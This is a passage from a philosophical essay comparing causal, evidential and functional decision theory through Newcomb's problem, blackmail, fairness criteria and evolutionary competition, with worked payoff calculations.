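Sjölander makes the idea of varying theories precise. He scores each theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker taught it to a whole population. He assumes that people have accurate models of their situation. If a theory affects people's lives only through the acts it recommends, CDT always scores at least as well as EDT. Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, because the theory may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing prediction if the policy-maker teaches CDT instead of EDT:

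```
CDT scores higher than EDT if    Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001
```

If the predictor bases her prediction on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT wins. Δ can be large if she reads eye movements or brain activity that a person's theory influences, in which case EDT wins. The same comparison holds for any theory that makes everyone take one box, provided the predictor doesn't distinguish between theories that give the same advice.

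In ordinary versions of the problem, FDT matches the better of the two older theories. A follower of FDT would take both boxes if she knew that the predictor based the prediction on age, and one box if she knew that her procedure influenced the prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points. FDT does worse when the forecast was made before anyone could have taught her anything. Teaching her FDT today would not alter a forecast from a billion years ago, so Δ is zero, but she still takes one box and scores $1,000 less than a two-boxer.

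Which theory a policy-maker should teach everyone is also a different question from which theory an individual should follow. In a prisoner's dilemma between complete strangers, teaching everyone to cooperate gives each person $1,000,000 and teaching everyone CDT gives each person $1,000, but any one person would still gain $1,000 by defecting. Sjölander's model assumes that people act independently, and he leaves interactions between them to future work.

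### A lifetime and its environment

Schwarz suggests asking which decision rule an engineer would choose for an agent that should collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. This measure gives FDT credit for the letters that never come, as the average does, but it also counts everything else that happens to the agent because of how it decides. Before the engineer can calculate anything, she needs to know:

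- how often the agent will meet each kind of problem, and how accurate the predictors are
- whether other people can detect the agent's dispositions, and from what age
- what the agent cares about, since a proud or caring CDT agent may behave much like an FDT agent
- whether anyone rewards or punishes agents for something other than their conduct in the problem at hand

Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge illustrates the last item. In it, a demon leaves agents who one-box in the original Newcomb problem with $1,000 and agents who two-box in that problem with $1,001,000.

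Suppose an agent will be considered by *B* blackmailers with an error rate of 0.09%, face *N* ordinary Newcomb problems with an opaque box and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and meet *R* infallible vengeful demons. If she doesn't foresee the demons, FDT's lead over CDT across her lifetime is:

```
100 × B  +  979,000 × N  −  1,000,000 × R
```

One demon cancels out what FDT would gain from 10,000 blackmailers, or from slightly more than one Newcomb problem. At this error rate, FDT's advantage in blackmail is so small that almost anything else in the environment could outweigh it.

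A reader of Schwarz's post replied that such demons are rare, while people often reward trustworthiness. This reply suits the question of how an agent will fare over a lifetime, because it is a claim about the world the agent will live in. It is also plausible, although some people reward the opposite character. A firm that wants a ruthless negotiator, for example, may prefer someone who would have taken both boxes. Schwarz answered that problems like Newcomb's may be common only if we assume people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing, so an honest person may have no temptation to overcome.

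I think FDT has a better defence if the agent knows about the demons. What her procedure outputs in Newcomb's problem then determines both the ordinary prediction and what the demon finds. If she expects to face one ordinary problem and one demon, one-boxing in the ordinary problem is worth $990,000 + $1,000 = $991,000 over the two, and two-boxing is worth $11,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,012,000. Under FDT she would then take both boxes and do as well as a causal agent. This defence doesn't work against someone who fines people for following FDT, because changing her output would not change her theory.

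### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem, since someone can always punish its followers for following it. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone one-boxes. One of their own examples of an unfair problem has a mind-reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's Revenge works in nearly the same way.

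They call this notion informal and admit that they have no simple formal test for it. A footnote describes one obstacle. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl, who follows CDT, may win it. The game seems unfair to Fiona, even though its outcome depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a matching game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They don't know how to construct such matching games in general, or whether one always exists.

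The dog-walking example shows how much the result depends on this step. Alice paid Fred $20 because she worked out that someone who follows FDT would return $9. The reader who devised the example calls it fair by any normal definition, because Alice doesn't respond to Fred's own theory. Fred ends up with $11 if he follows FDT and $20 if he follows CDT. But if we match the games, the Fred who follows CDT deals with an Alice who studied CDT instead. She would work out that he would keep all the money, so she would pay him only $10. The Fred who follows FDT therefore gets $9 less than the other Fred when both meet the same Alice, but $1 more when each meets an Alice who studied his own theory.

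Schwarz objects that the notion of fairness is "tailored to FDT". He asks what it means for the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour:

- If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, and its supporters will say that this is the right standard.
- If it means that the outcome would have been different had she acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.
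- FDT comes out ahead in many problems only if the outcome may also depend on her behaviour by way of her decision function, which is the kind of dependence that FDT counts and CDT does not.

He also sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge. The demon favours people disposed to one-box in the first and people disposed to two-box in the second.

Here Schwarz seems to go too far. In Newcomb's problem, whether the million is there depends on how people would act in that problem, while in Newcomb's Revenge it doesn't depend on what they would do in front of the demon's boxes. One can state this contrast without mentioning FDT, and it gives some reason to treat the cases differently when testing a theory's advice.

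His general charge is harder to answer, because fairness also depends on where a problem begins. Suppose the blackmail problem begins when the victim opens the letter. She knows that the program is running and that the blackmailer misjudged her. Her beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on whether she pays. This looks like a fair problem, and FDT does worse by $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares get the result they want only if the problem begins before the prediction. Causal decision theorists have no reason to accept that starting point if they think the victim's choice begins with the letter.

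Greene uses a weaker condition, which excludes only problems where the rewards essentially refer to the theory an agent follows, such as a prize for being an evidential decision theorist. This rules out alphabetical decision theory's benefactor without assuming any particular kind of dependence. But it seems to allow Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon responds to what people would do, not to the theory they follow. So under this more neutral condition, FDT can lose on a fair problem, at least when its followers don't expect the demon.

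### Evolutionary tests

Another way to compare theories by their results is to have them compete for survival. To make FDT more concrete, Topper (2020) places it in an evolutionary environment where it competes directly against other theories. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on more classical problems from game theory, and argues for extending it to human problems.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the result of such a competition depends heavily on what the players know about each other. Let *f* be the share of FDT players in a population where everyone else follows CDT and pairs form at random. With the payoffs of the twin case, the average results are:

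```
Players can recognise each other's theory:
    FDT:   f × 1,000,000 + (1 − f) × 1,000
    CDT:   1,000

Players cannot recognise each other's theory:
    FDT:   f × 1,000,000
    CDT:   f × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

If players can recognize each other's decision theory, FDT players cooperate only with each other, earn more than CDT players whenever their share of the population, *f*, is above zero, and take over the population. If players can't recognize each other's theory, *f* is also the chance that an FDT player's opponent uses the same procedure, so FDT recommends cooperating with everyone as long as *f* is above 0.001. CDT players defect and always earn $1,000 more than the FDT players who cooperate. If more successful players leave more descendants, the share of FDT players falls to about one in a thousand, where FDT recommends defecting too.

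FDT's advice is still good for its followers in the meantime. When half the players follow each theory, FDT players average $500,000 and CDT players average $501,000, whereas everyone would get $1,000 if FDT recommended defecting. But natural selection favours players who do better than their neighbours, so it favours the CDT players, even though they do well only because the FDT players cooperate.

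Something similar would happen with blackmail if blackmailers needed to make a profit. Suppose a blackmailer considers people at random and mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. She gains $1,000 from each payer. Each mistake costs both her and the refuser $1,000,000, so she loses an average of $900 for each refuser she considers. Refusers also lose an average of $900 per encounter, which is $100 less than payers lose, so refusers would spread. Once payers made up less than about 47% of the population, blackmail would stop being profitable and the blackmailers would give up. The remaining payers would then be as safe as the refusers.
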